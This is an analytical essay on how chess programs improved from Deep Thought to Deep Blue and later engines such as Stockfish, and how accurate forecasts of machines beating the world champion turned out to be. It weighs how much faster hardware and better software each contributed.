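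## Deep Thought, Deep Blue and the scoring of the forecasts, 1989 to 1997

The machine that beat Kasparov in May 1997 was much slower than the one the Deep Thought team had planned in 1990. It had fewer than half the planned chips and searched between an eighth and a fifth of the planned billion positions per second.

### Planned and delivered speed

Deep Thought first played Kasparov in a two-game exhibition match in New York in October 1989. The team used an experimental six-processor version that could examine more than two million positions per second, but Kasparov won both games easily. The software for running several processors together had defects, so Hsu and colleagues went back to two processors for an exhibition game against Karpov the following February. Deep Thought played one of its best games for 50 moves, then blundered in a drawn position and lost. The team thought six processors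 would have been fast enough to avoid the blunder.

Chabris writes in *The Last Human Champion?* that the schedule for the billion-position machine was too ambitious for a team of three. Hsu worked on the new chip alone for years, and the project came close to cancellation more than once. Meanwhile, the team competed with Deep Thought II, which used the old chip but had up to 24 processors. Chabris puts its speed at 3 to 5 million positions per second. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, put it at 4 to 7 million and report that processors failed over the years and nobody replaced them. The team's best machine therefore probably became slower between 1991 and 1995.

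Its results were mixed. In 1993 it beat the Danish national team 3–1, but Regan records that it scored only 1.5 out of 4 that year against Bent Larsen, whom the much slower Deep Thought had beaten in 1988. At the world computer championship in May 1995, it lost to a program running on a personal computer.

The first of Hsu's new chips arrived in September 1995 but had faults, and a corrected version followed in January 1996. The team had the complete machine, now called Deep Blue, for only about two weeks before it played Kasparov in February.

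| Machine | Date | Chess processors | Positions per second | Result against Kasparov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Thought, experimental version | October 1989 | 6 | over 2 million | lost 2–0 |
| Successor planned in 1990 | 1992 | 1,000 | 1 billion | never built |
| Deep Thought II | 1991–1995 | 14 to 24 | 3 to 7 million | no match |
| Deep Blue | February 1996 | 216 | 50 to 100 million | lost 4–2 |
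| Deep Blue | May 1997 | 480 | 100 to 200 million | won 3.5–2.5 |

The 1997 machine fell short of the plan in three ways. It had 480 chips instead of 1,000, and each examined 2 to 2.5 million positions per second instead of 3 million. The chips also spent much of their time idle or on work that did not count, because it is hard to divide one search among hundreds of processors. At full efficiency they would have examined about a billion positions per second, but Hsu gives the sustained speed as 200 million. Campbell and his co-authors measured an average of 126 million during the match, counting only searches longer than a minute.

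Between August 1988 and May 1997, speed rose from Deep Thought's 750,000 positions per second to Deep Blue's 200 million, doubling about eight times, or once every 13 months on average. Most of the increase came in one step, between the middle of 1995 and the arrival of Deep Blue less than a year later. Steady doubling would have produced a machine running at about 60 million positions per second by the middle of 1995, but the team's machine at that time ran at about 5 million.

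### Why the team turned to chess knowledge

Deep Blue won the first game of the 1996 match, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion under the normal match time limit. Kasparov won the second, and two draws left the score at 2–2. In the fifth game, he offered a draw after 23 moves. The team declined because they wanted to learn more about the machine, although its evaluation slightly favoured Kasparov. Deep Blue lost that game and the next, in which it finished a pawn ahead but with its pieces so boxed in that they could barely move. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who advised the team, said, "Deep Blue still doesn't play chess that well."

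Hsu concluded that speed had not been enough. He compared the defeat with Levy's 4–0 win over Cray Blitz in 1984, when Levy and the program were of similar strength on paper. In both matches the human player found gaps in the machine's chess knowledge and kept exploiting them. A machine earns its rating against many opponents, most of whom play it once and have little chance to study it, but a match opponent can use the same weakness again the next day. *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*, Hsu's slides for a talk after the 1997 match, describes Deep Thought as a grandmaster in tournaments but not in matches.

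All the forecasts based on ratings used tournament results to predict a match. This was a problem because a machine with the same rating as the champion might still lose to him if he could study it.

After the 1996 match the team decided Deep Blue searched well enough, and they spent most of the next year on its evaluation function. They raised the number of features it recognised from about 6,400 to more than 8,000, adding many of the new ones in response to mistakes in the games against Kasparov and Benjamin. Joe Hoane, who wrote much of the software, had thought he and Hsu could make the machine up to five times as fast, but they settled for about twice the speed, mostly by adding chips.

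One of the new features concerned rooks. A rook is usually worth more when none of its own side's pawns block its file. Deep Blue gave a rook about half of that extra value if the pawn in front of it could capture an enemy pawn, since the capture would open the file. Campbell and colleagues call this feature critically important in the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won.

In an ordinary chess program, each feature added to the evaluation takes time to calculate and reduces the search depth. Deep Blue's chips calculated the evaluation in hardware, which took about the same time however many features it used, so the team could add knowledge without slowing the search. But once the chips were manufactured, the team could not add features and could only change the weight of each one, which they did between games.

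The team's test games give some idea of how much the new knowledge improved the machine's play. Before the 1996 match, Deep Blue Jr., a small version with 24 chips, played two games against each of three American grandmasters and scored 2.5 out of 6. In 1997, with 24 of the new chips, it scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Under the Elo formula, the first score puts the machine 58 points below its opponents and the second at least 191 above them. The new chips were only about 25% faster, or a third of a doubling, so most of the difference should have come from better evaluation. But six games is a tiny sample, some of the opponents changed between the two tests, and the later ones were helping to test the machine.

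Hsu also played a single chip, slowed by a hardware fault, against two leading commercial programs. It ran at about the same speed as its opponents and won all ten games. He calculated with 95% confidence that it was at least 200 points stronger than they were, but warned that the result had no bearing on its real playing strength because it had won by repeatedly exploiting the same weaknesses.

Hans Berliner's group warned in 1990 against relying on speed. Their summary of the HiTech and LoTech experiments, which Regan quotes, concluded that deeper search without more knowledge "will not in any foreseeable time lead to World Championship level chess". Regan places Deep Blue's eventual strength between this pessimistic forecast and the Deep Thought team's forecast of a 3400 rating. The match results partly support Berliner's group, since Deep Blue lost when it searched about 100 million positions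 per second and won after its designers had added knowledge. But they had also made it faster, so the two matches cannot separate the effects of knowledge and speed.

Regan's own analysis casts some doubt on the improvement. He used a strong modern program to judge each move, then converted the quality of the moves into a rating that does not depend on who won. Deep Blue's rating was 2915 in 1996 and 2850 in 1997. The margins of error are about 200 points either way, so the 1997 machine could easily have been stronger, but these ratings are not evidence that it was. Kasparov's moves rated only 2610 in 1996 and 2585 in 1997, far below his usual standard.

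### How deep Deep Blue searched

In three minutes, the 1997 Deep Blue completed a full-width search of 12.2 plies on average. It also followed forcing lines, such as a series of checks and captures, to about 40 plies. The time spent on these extensions reduced the depth of its full-width search by about two plies.

A forecaster could have predicted the 12.2 plies from Belle's eight plies at 160,000 positions per second and its branching factor of 5.5:

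depth = 8 + log(200,000,000 / 160,000) / log 5.5 ≈ 8 + 4.2 = 12.2 plies

The measured average of 126 million positions per second gives a depth of 11.9 plies. Hsu wrote that every four plies multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand, which implies almost the same branching factor, 5.6 per ply. The exact agreement is partly luck, because Deep Blue would have searched about 14 plies without its extensions. Still, depth grew roughly with the logarithm of speed over a thousandfold increase in speed.

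Ken Thompson's estimate that a world-class machine would need 12 or 13 plies was very close. His caution about whether such a machine would win also fits the two matches well. But he described the estimate in an interview eight years after the match, and he may have remembered it as more accurate than it was.

Raj Reddy's figure of 16 million positions per second for a similar depth was much too low. The Deep Blue that lost in 1996 was about six times as fast. By his method, a search of 12.2 plies requires about 340 million positions per move, but Deep Blue examined between 23 and 36 billion in three minutes.

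Hsu explained the project with a chart that plotted FIDE ratings from 1200 to 3600 against "normalized search depth" from 4 to 13 plies. He plotted Belle at each depth from four to eight plies, followed by HiTech, Deep Thought and the Deep Blue prototype (also called Deep Thought II). The chart also shows Kasparov's rating and an area labelled "Deep Blue Target Zone", where the team wanted the new machine to be.

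The chart shows a speed trend like those Newborn and Thompson had drawn, and it combines their two methods. Belle's points show one program searching to different depths, while the later points show different machines running different software. The target was an area rather than a single rating, so the team committed to much less than it had with its earlier figure of 3400. Beside the chart, Hsu wrote that speed alone might not be enough.

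Moravec drew a similar graph. Regan points out that the machines up to Deep Thought II lie close to a straight line on it, but Deep Blue falls well below that line. Moravec put Deep Thought II near 2700 at 11 plies and Deep Blue at no more than 2750 at 13, so the two extra plies added at most about 50 points. His ratings are too uncertain for such a small difference to be reliable, but the machines' results also suggest that extra speed was helping less than before.

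### What each doubling added

Deep Thought had an official rating of 2552 in 1990, at 750,000 positions per second. Hsu estimated Deep Blue's performance in the 1997 match at about 2875, based on its score against Kasparov, whose rating was about 2815. Regan's estimate from the moves is 2850. With Regan's figure and a speed of 200 million, the gains were

number of doublings = log2(200,000,000 / 750,000) ≈ 8.06

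rating gain = 2850 − 2552 = 298 points

gain per doubling = 298 / 8.06 ≈ 37 points

gain per year = 298 / 7 ≈ 43 points

However, 2552 is an American rating and 2850 is a FIDE rating. Today's conversion puts 2552 at 2482 FIDE, so the gain is 368 points, or 46 per doubling and 53 per year.

Other reasonable choices of rating and speed change the result slightly. Deep Thought performed above 2600 on the American scale after reaching its full speed, and starting from that level gives about 40 points per doubling. Starting from 2482 and using Deep Blue's average speed of 126 million positions per second gives about 50.

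The largest uncertainty comes from the length of the match. Deep Blue won two games, drew three and lost one, an average of 0.58 points per game. Allowing for the draws, the standard error of that average is about 0.14, so the 95% range runs from 31% to 86%. Against a player rated 2815, those scores correspond to ratings of about 2675 and 3125. Measured from 2482, the gain per doubling could therefore be anything from 24 to 80 points. (Even this range is approximate, since the method is meant for larger samples.)

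Two of Kasparov's mistakes raised the estimate considerably. He resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn by perpetual check, which neither he nor Deep Blue had seen. In the sixth, he apparently played two opening moves in the wrong order, and he lost in 19 moves. His spokesman later confirmed the mix-up, according to Chabris in *Brave New Chess World*. If Kasparov had drawn the second game, the match would have ended 3–3 and Deep Blue's performance rating would have been 2815. If he had drawn both games, it would have been about 2757, and Kasparov would have won the match.

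The 1996 and 1997 matches together nearly rule out the Deep Thought team's assumption that each extra ply adds 200 rating points, or 77 per doubling of speed, though a single six-game match could not. With a starting rating of 2600 on the American scale, about 2529 FIDE, the assumption gives a rating of about 3075 for the 1996 machine at 100 million positions per second and 3150 for the 1997 machine at 200 million. Against Kasparov, rated 2815, the machines should have scored about 4.9 and 5.2 points, or roughly 10 out of 12, but they scored 5.5 in total. Chance alone would seldom produce a shortfall that large, although Kasparov's ability to exploit the machines' weaknesses may explain part of it.

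The best estimate is therefore that each doubling of speed was worth about 40 to 50 points, about half what Newborn's rule and the experiments with Belle had suggested. Speed alone probably added less, because the team also improved the search and the evaluation during those seven years. Robinson, who had assumed 40 points per doubling above a rating of 2500, came closest.

The gain per year, on the other hand, was close to Berliner's 45 points. Each doubling of speed added less than the experiments had suggested, but there were eight doublings in seven years. If speed had doubled only every 18 months, as Kurzweil assumed, there would have been fewer than five doublings, and at 46 points each the machine would have reached only about 2700.

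### The forecasts scored

After Kasparov beat Deep Thought in 1989, Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery predicted that a computer would be world champion within four years, as COMPUTE! (1990) reported.

The table compares each forecast with the match in May 1997, unless it names another event. "Early" means the predicted date came before the event. Where a forecaster gave only a deadline and the event came first, the table shows how many years were left until the deadline.

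| Forecaster | Year made | Method | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1986 | calendar trend | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Berliner | by 1990 | calendar trend | 1998 | 1 year late |
| Kurzweil | 1992 | calendar trend | early 1997, implied by his figures | a few months early |
| Thompson | Belle years, recalled in 2005 | search depth | 12 to 13 plies | none; Deep Blue reached 12.2 |
| Reddy | 1988 | depth and speed | near-championship play by the early 1990s, at 16 million positions per second | about 4 years early; speed about 6 times too low |
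| Hsu and colleagues | 1990 | speed trend | perhaps 1992; rating of 3400 | 5 years early; about 450 points too high |
| Robinson | about 1990 | speed trend, with smaller gains | a machine rated near 3000 possible by 1995 | about 2 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | hardware calculation | 1999 to 2044 | 2 to 47 years late |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | judgement | by 1967 | 30 years early |
| McCarthy and Michie | 1968 | judgement | Levy beaten by 1978 | 11 years early |
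| Levy | 1973 | judgement | a computer champion is science fiction | wrong after 24 years |
| Levy | 1978 | judgement | 1988 to 1998 | none |
| Kasparov | 1988 | judgement | no grandmaster beaten before 2000 | wrong after 10 months |
| Median of 43 experts | 1989 | survey | about 2000 | 3 years late |
| Hsu | 1989 | survey answer | 1994 | 3 years early |
| Hyatt | 1989 | survey answer | 2000 | 3 years late |
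| Levy | 1989 | survey answer | 2014 | 17 years late |
| Cahlander | 1989 | survey answer | never | wrong after 8 years |
| Adams | 1990 | judgement | by 1994 | 3 years early |
| Kurzweil | 1990 | judgement, after citing Berliner | by 2000 | none; 3 years left |
| Marsland | 1991 | judgement about cheap hardware | by 2016 | none; 19 years left |
| Schaeffer | 1991 | judgement | not "for a long time to come" | wrong after 6 years |
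| Eassa | 1993 | judgement | 2003 | 6 years late |
| Wedding | 1993 | judgement | 2020 | 23 years late |
| Hyatt | 1993 | judgement | 2010 to 2020 | 13 to 23 years late |
| López-Ortiz | 1993 | judgement | by 2022 | none; 25 years left |

In Reddy's row, the date of near-championship play is 1996 because Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games that year. The rating error for Hsu and colleagues is based on their figure of 3400, converted to about 3314 on the FIDE scale.

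All three calendar trends came within about three years of the actual date. They are not three independent successes, because Kurzweil took his rate from Berliner. They were also made only five to eleven years ahead, when machines were already much stronger than in Simon's time, so it is fairer to compare them with judgements from the same period. Several of those judgements, including the median answer to the 1989 survey, were as close as Levy's trend, but individual experts missed by as much as 23 years. Levy's graph was much more accurate than the judgement he made three years later.

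The speed forecasts went wrong at different steps. Reddy chose a reasonable search depth but greatly underestimated the speed needed to reach it. Robinson's rating gain per doubling of speed was about right, but he thought researchers could reach 3.75 billion positions per second by 1995. Hsu and colleagues overestimated the gain per doubling and expected their machine to be ready too soon. The second mistake affected their predicted date more, because even at 46 points per doubling, a billion positions per second would have given a FIDE rating of about 2960, well above Kasparov's. That estimate is generous for a machine built in 1992, which would have lacked the chess knowledge the team added later.

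Forecasts of the champion's first loss in a single game were more accurate. In 1993 Don Wedding and Paul Rubin both correctly guessed 1996. Roy Eassa's guess of 1993 was three years early, and Marsland's deadline of 2001 was met five years early. A single game is easier for a machine to win than a match, but this does not explain why Wedding allowed another 24 years for a match win.

Ratings would also have been a better guide than expert opinion just before the 1997 match. According to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997), most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six because he had dominated the end of the previous match. Extending Deep Thought's 1990 rating by 45 points a year gives 2867 on the American scale in 1997, or about 2790 FIDE. A machine with that rating should have scored about 2.8 points against Kasparov, a nearly even result.

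### Levy's verdict on Deep Blue

Levy's "Crystal Balls" (1997) compared past predictions with extrapolations by speed and by year. Levy also considered whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov. He answered that it clearly belonged among the world's top four players, with Kasparov, Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

Two such extrapolations from Deep Thought's figures give very different ratings for Deep Blue in 1997. A gain of 45 points a year gives about 2790, just below Kasparov's rating, while a gain of 77 points per doubling of speed gives about 3150, far above any human player's. Levy's verdict fits the lower figure much better.

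Schaeffer and Plaat were similarly cautious. They thought that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances, and that Deep Blue had yet to show it could beat the other leading grandmasters. They suggested that Karpov's positional style might give it trouble. They also thought that Kasparov had prepared badly because he refused to believe Deep Blue could be much better than commercial programs, and that he had chosen openings he rarely played.

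These doubts affect the scoring of the forecasts. Berliner and Levy extrapolated to the point where a machine would equal the champion, and the 1997 result is consistent with Deep Blue having just reached it. A forecast that machines would be clearly stronger than every human player would have to be compared with a later date. López-Ortiz does better on this view because he predicted in 1993 that the machine would be as good as the top three players by 1998, which was almost exactly Levy's assessment.

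More games would have settled how strong Deep Blue was. Kasparov challenged IBM to a ten-game match that autumn, but the company retired the machine within months of the victory, according to AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022). The 1997 version never played another opponent under match conditions.

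## What happened to the trend after 1997

After IBM retired Deep Blue, the best chess machines were mostly commercial programs running on much slower computers. Their results are a stricter test of the forecasts than the 1997 match, because nobody had used those results to draw the trend lines.

### The drawn matches of 2002 and 2003

In October 2002 Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, played eight games in Bahrain against Deep Fritz, a commercial program. Mail & Guardian's *Do not pass Go* (2002) reported that he could only draw the match. In 2003 Kasparov drew two matches in New York, 3–3 against Deep Junior and 2–2 against X3D Fritz. *The Year 2003 in Review* records one win per side in each match. Kasparov later wrote that the programs ran on servers anyone could buy.

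According to the chess statistician Sonas (2003) in *Man vs Machine*, top grandmasters had been roughly 300 rating points stronger than computers a decade earlier. At Berliner's rate of 45 points a year, computers would have closed that gap around 2000 and led by about 135 rating points in 2003. They should then have scored about 12.3 out of 18 in these three matches, but they scored 9. If 40% of the games had a winner, as in Kasparov's two matches, the rating gap estimated from these scores has a margin of error of about 100 points either way. The programs had therefore probably fallen a little behind the trend.

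### Kurzweil and Sonas disagree

Kurzweil thought Deep Fritz had only drawn because it was slow. His article about the Bahrain match, which Tueschen (2003), in *Ray Kurzweil is incompetent for computer chess*, quotes at length, compares its speed with Deep Blue's in two ways. The first starts from a personal computer of 1997. Kurzweil assumed that such computers had doubled in speed every year, so those of 2002 were 32 times as fast. Deep Fritz used eight of them:

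Deep Fritz = 8 × 32 = 256 personal computers of 1997

Deep Blue = 256 chess processors × 100 = 25,600 personal computers of 1997

This made Deep Blue 100 times as fast as Deep Fritz. However, the 1997 machine had 480 processors, not 256, which would raise the ratio to about 190. His second comparison used the reported speeds of 2.5 million positions per second for Deep Fritz and 200 million for Deep Blue, which put Deep Fritz at about 1.3% of Deep Blue's speed.

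Kurzweil thought Deep Fritz played about as well as Deep Blue because it was better at deciding which lines to ignore. Deep Blue's 80-fold advantage in speed is 6.3 doublings, and it had gained 40 to 50 rating points per doubling. If Kurzweil was right, better software therefore added 250 to 320 points in only five years. This estimate assumes the two machines were equally strong, but they never played each other.

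Kurzweil expected a program like Deep Fritz to reach 200 million positions per second in six years, about the time an 80-fold increase takes if speed doubles every year. He also predicted that such programs on ordinary personal computers "will routinely defeat all humans later in this decade" (reproduced in Hugh, 2002, *Kurzweil Says It's Just a Matter of Time*).

Rolf Tueschen objected that the result of a commercial show match depended on how Kramnik chose to play, so it was not evidence of the program's strength. He also disputed Kurzweil's remark that top ratings still just below 2800 showed humans had made no progress in five years. Ratings measure players against each other, so if all the leading players improve together, their ratings need not change.

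Sonas thought human players were improving. He collected games between computers on the best available hardware and people rated 2700 or higher, leaving out very fast games. The last seven matches had all ended in draws. "I don't believe that computers will inevitably surpass the top humans," he wrote, adding that if they did, it might take many more years.

The main evidence against him was a rating list published by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays thousands of games between programs on standard hardware. Its top rating passed 2600 in about 1999 and 2800 in July 2003. In a later article, *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, Sonas attributed about 40 points a year of this rise to faster hardware and 30 to better software.

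He argued that programs were not gaining 70 points a year against people, because searching deeper helped less against a human than against an older program. Programmers could also find weaknesses in the opening moves stored in older programs and prepare to exploit them, but this was little help against a grandmaster.

The association had originally set the level of its ratings using 337 games between computers and Swedish players from 1987 to 1991. In August 2000 it compared the ratings with about 100 more recent games against people, found them too high, and lowered them all by 100 points. Sonas thought they had been drifting too high again since then.

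His doubts about the list were reasonable, but his own figures for games against people also show computers improving quickly. Their performance rating was 2444 in 1995–1997, 2647 in 1998–2000 and 2709 in 2001–2003. From the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, they gained

(2709 − 2444) / 6 ≈ 44 points per year

which is almost exactly Berliner's rate. At that rate, computers would reach Kasparov's peak of 2851 in 2005. At the slower rate of the last three years, about 21 points a year, they would reach it in 2009.

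Sonas discounted the computers' recent gains because they came from games against weaker players. Players rated above 2550 were doing as well against computers as they had five years earlier. In a passage quoted in Coding Horror's *Chess*, he wrote that the top 20 players were drawing their matches and the rest of the top 200 were scoring 35% to 40%, as they had a few years before. He concluded that the top humans were improving as fast as the machines. But a score of 35% to 40% put the computers 70 to 110 rating points ahead of most of the top 200, and seven drawn matches were too few to show that the best players were keeping up.

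He also found that computers scored better in the later games of a match, probably because their opponents were tired, and advised grandmasters to play shorter matches. Jeff Atwood, the programmer who writes Coding Horror, agreed with Sonas that the best players were not falling behind computers. He doubted that faster computers or better programs would make much difference.

### The programs pull ahead

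The drawn matches soon ended. In Bilbao in 2004, Fritz, Deep Junior and a machine called Hydra scored 8.5 points out of 12 against human opponents. The following June, Hydra beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5.5–0.5. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* attributed the change to Kasparov's retirement and to programmers learning to counter the strategies that people used against computers. Sonas had hoped that those strategies would improve faster than the programs.

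In 2006 Kramnik played Deep Fritz again and lost 4–2. A 2007 commentary in Chess Daily News recalled that he overlooked an immediate checkmate in one game. If he had drawn that game, he would have lost 3.5–2.5, the same score by which Kasparov lost in 1997.

Regan rated the moves in these matches by the same method he had used for Deep Blue:

| Year | Program | Opponent | Program's score | Rating of program's moves | Rating of opponent's moves |
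|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 8 | 3055 | 2885 |
| 2003 | Deep Junior | Kasparov | 3 out of 6 | 2855 | 2750 |
| 2003 | X3D Fritz | Kasparov | 2 out of 4 | 2955 | 2475 |
| 2005 | Hydra | Adams | 5.5 out of 6 | 3160 | 2825 |
| 2006 | Deep Fritz | Kramnik | 4 out of 6 | 2985 | 2740 |

The programs' moves rated higher than their opponents' in every match, including the three draws. The margins of error run from 115 to 395 points, so no single row is strong evidence. Together, the rows suggest that the programs were already playing better in 2002 and 2003, and that the drawn scores overstated how well their opponents had played.

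AI Impacts dates the crossing on the Swedish list to 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902, above Kasparov's peak of 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* puts it a year earlier, with Shredder 9. Both dates depend on how the list's ratings are calibrated. If they had again drifted 100 points too high, Rybka's true rating would have been about 2800, and the crossing would have come a year or two later.

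Programs on ordinary computers passed the best human rating eight or nine years after Deep Blue's win. Kurzweil had correctly predicted that they would do so within the decade. In 2009, Pocket Fritz, a program running on a mobile phone, scored 9.5 out of 10 in a tournament against people.

His forecast of speed was much too optimistic. A good desktop processor running Stockfish examined about 10 million positions per second in 2013 and 78 million in 2021. Eight such processors together would have reached 200 million around 2017, nine years later than he expected. (Programs count positions differently, so the comparison is rough.) The programs still became strong enough on time because better software made up for the slower hardware.

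The yearly gain also stayed close to the rates that forecasters had used before 1997:

| Source of ratings | Period | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| Berliner's estimate | before 1990 | 45 |
| Swedish list, 1631 to 2902 | 1984–2006 | 58 |
| Sonas, computers against people | 1996–2002 | 44 |
| Swedish list, 2902 to 3558 | 2006–2020 | 47 |

The Swedish figures include the correction of 2000. Without it, the rate before 2006 would have been about 62 points a year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the list between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was equal to about four years of normal progress. It came when the association simultaneously moved some programs to a faster computer and added a much stronger program, Rybka 3.

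### What a doubling of speed was worth

The speed trend changed much more than the calendar trend. Experiments in the 1990s, which Heinz reviewed in a newsgroup discussion started by Arsenault, had still found large gains. In 1994 Peter Mysliwietz ran the program Zugzwang on more and more processors and found that it gained an average of 109 rating points per doubling of speed over nine doublings. In 1997 Junghanns and his colleagues measured a gain of about 200 points per ply for their program The Turk, with slightly larger gains at greater depths. Neither experiment was large enough to show whether the gains were shrinking.

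Also in 1997, Hyatt and Newborn had the program Crafty search 347 positions to 14 plies. From the ninth ply to the fourteenth, each new ply changed the chosen move in 15% to 17% of positions. As in Newborn's 1985 test with Belle, counting changed moves does not show how much better the new ones are, so this result does not establish that the deeper plies were as useful as the earlier ones.

Heinz settled the question for one program, Fritz 6, with a much larger experiment in 2000. The program played 17,150 games against itself, in matches between neighbouring search depths from 5 to 12 plies. Heinz found with 95% statistical confidence that the deeper version's advantage shrank as depth increased. Haworth later recalculated the confidence levels in *Self-Play* and found that they were higher than Heinz had thought.

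Kai Laskos measured how quickly the gains shrink, using Houdini 3, one of the strongest programs of 2013. In each match, one version of the program could examine twice as many positions per move as the other.

| Positions per move | Points gained from the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 303 |
| 8,000 | 280 |
| 16,000 | 237 |
| 32,000 | 208 |
| 64,000 | 179 |
| 128,000 | 156 |
| 256,000 | 136 |
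| 512,000 | 134 |
| 1 million | 115 |
| 2 million | 93 |
| 4 million | 79 |

The eleven doublings added 1,920 points, 820 of them from the first three doublings and only 287 from the last three. Newborn's figure of 100 points per doubling was correct for Houdini at between one and two million positions per move, but too low for smaller searches and too high for larger ones.

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Laskos fitted a formula to his results. If a program examines N positions per move, doubling that number adds about

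18,100 / (log N)² points

where log is the natural logarithm. For 2 million positions this gives 86 points, a little above the measured 79. For the 36 billion positions that Deep Blue could examine in three minutes, it gives 31. That is somewhat below the 40 to 50 points per doubling that Deep Blue achieved between 1990 and 1997, but part of Deep Blue's gain came from better software.

The gain from a doubling depends on the program as well as on the size of the search. Michael Hippke repeated the experiment with Stockfish 8 and reported the results on the internet forum LessWrong. The gain fell below 70 points at about 1 million positions per move, compared with about 4 million for Houdini. In his largest searches, a doubling added only 14 points, but that figure came from 100 games, too few to distinguish it from zero.

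Regan described the same decline in *The New Chess World Champion* (2014). He wrote that programmers had once estimated a gain of 50 points per doubling, but ten years later their estimate was closer to 30. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (March 2026), Blass put the gain for the best programs at "almost 0", compared with about 70 in the past. Another participant disagreed, arguing that doubling the speed is the same as doubling the thinking time and should help a program find better moves.

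### How draws limit the gains

A program can play better without gaining many rating points if most of its games end in draws. Suppose the weaker of two programs never wins but draws a fraction q of the games. The stronger one then scores 1 − q/2, and the largest possible gap between their ratings is

gap = 400 × log10((1 − q/2) / (q/2))

| Share of games the weaker side draws | Stronger side's score | Rating gap |
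|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 99.9% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 50 | 99% | 798 |
| 1 in 5 | 90% | 382 |
| 1 in 2 | 75% | 191 |
| 9 in 10 | 55% | 35 |
| 99 in 100 | 50.5% | 3 |

If the weaker program can draw nine games in ten, even a perfect opponent will be rated only 35 points above it.

Draws become more common as programs get more time. On CCRL, a rating list maintained by computer-chess enthusiasts, 31.0% of games ended in draws when programs had four minutes for 40 moves and 37.2% when they had 40 minutes, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. These averages include many weaker programs. Komodo and Stockfish drew 53 of their 64 games in the final of a leading computer tournament in 2014, according to Regan.

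By the 2020s the best programs drew nearly every long game against each other from the normal starting position. The Stockfish project's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the draws hide differences in strength. Testers therefore start games from positions that already favour one side, and each program can play each position once with each colour. The measured gain in strength depends heavily on which positions they choose.

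Other improvements are also worth less to a stronger program. Endgame tables list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. *Useful data*, a page of measurements by Stockfish's developers, shows that tables for up to six pieces added 15.8 points to Stockfish 8 but only 2.7 to Stockfish 15. The decline began with Stockfish 12, which needed the tables less because it introduced a neural network to evaluate positions.

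Both sides in the 2026 argument could therefore be right. Doubling a program's speed may still improve some of its moves, yet add almost no rating points if the opponent was going to draw anyway. A human player would rarely notice the difference, because they would have little chance of drawing against either version.

### Separating hardware from software

Ratings kept following the calendar trend while each doubling of speed added fewer points, so software must have supplied much of the progress. In a 2014 experiment cited by Regan, a current program on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old program on hardware fifty times as fast. Fifty times the speed is 5.6 doublings, so at 50 points per doubling, ten years of better software were worth more than 280 points.

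In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Hippke asked how slow a computer could be and still play at Kasparov's level with modern software. He had Stockfish 8 play 10,000 matches against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs with known ratings, which gave him a rating for each number of positions examined. He then used old speed tests to work out which processors could have examined that many positions in a tournament game.

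Stockfish 8's rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 million instructions per second (MIPS). A 100 MHz 486-DX4 processor, which Intel introduced in 1994, runs at about 70 MIPS. So with the software of 2020, an ordinary desktop computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did.

According to Hippke's follow-up, Stockfish 8 examines about 6,200 positions per second on a 1995 desktop with a 75 MHz Pentium. Deep Blue examined over 30,000 times as many. That ratio is much larger than the factor of 100 to 1,000 that Hippke gives for progress in software, because he was comparing Stockfish with older programs for personal computers, which used their speed much more efficiently than Deep Blue did.

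Hippke did not run the test on a real 486. He kept the memory the same throughout, although a 1994 computer would have had much less. He estimated that his figures for computing power could be off by perhaps 20%, and the years he matched to processors by up to two years. Most of the matches were between versions of one program, which tends to exaggerate rating differences. If this made the slow versions look weaker than they were, an even slower machine would have been enough. None of these errors is likely to change the conclusion that a mid-1990s desktop computer was fast enough, or nearly so.

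The result also depends on the kind of software. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old processor.

In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) tried to divide recent progress between hardware and software. He compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times as fast. Running Stockfish 3 eight times as fast added 189 points, but it had to run 32 times as fast to equal Stockfish 13.

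The gap between the two versions on equal hardware was 379 points on the CCRL list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests. Hippke divided 189 by each of these and concluded that computing power explained 30% to 50% of the progress. But a gap measured on equal hardware is due to software alone, and the gain from faster hardware comes on top of it. The share due to hardware should therefore be

189 / (189 + 379) ≈ 33%

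189 / (189 + 631) ≈ 23%

Counting doublings of speed gives a similar result. Hardware supplied three doublings and software the equivalent of five, so hardware accounted for three eighths, or 38%. Software was responsible for roughly two thirds to three quarters of the progress between 2013 and 2021. All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and the split might be different at tournament speed.

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. It fits a straight line to the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 against the logarithm of their computing power. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points, or 73 per doubling. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, and the paper attributes the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms.

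However, this 88% is not hardware's share of the progress. Suppose computers double in speed every two years and each doubling adds 40 points, while better software adds 20 points every year. Ratings then rise by 80 points with each doubling. On a graph of rating against speed, every program lies exactly on a line, so speed explains 100% of the variation even though half of the gain came from software. Because hardware and software improved together for sixty years, a regression on computing power alone attributes the gains from both to hardware.

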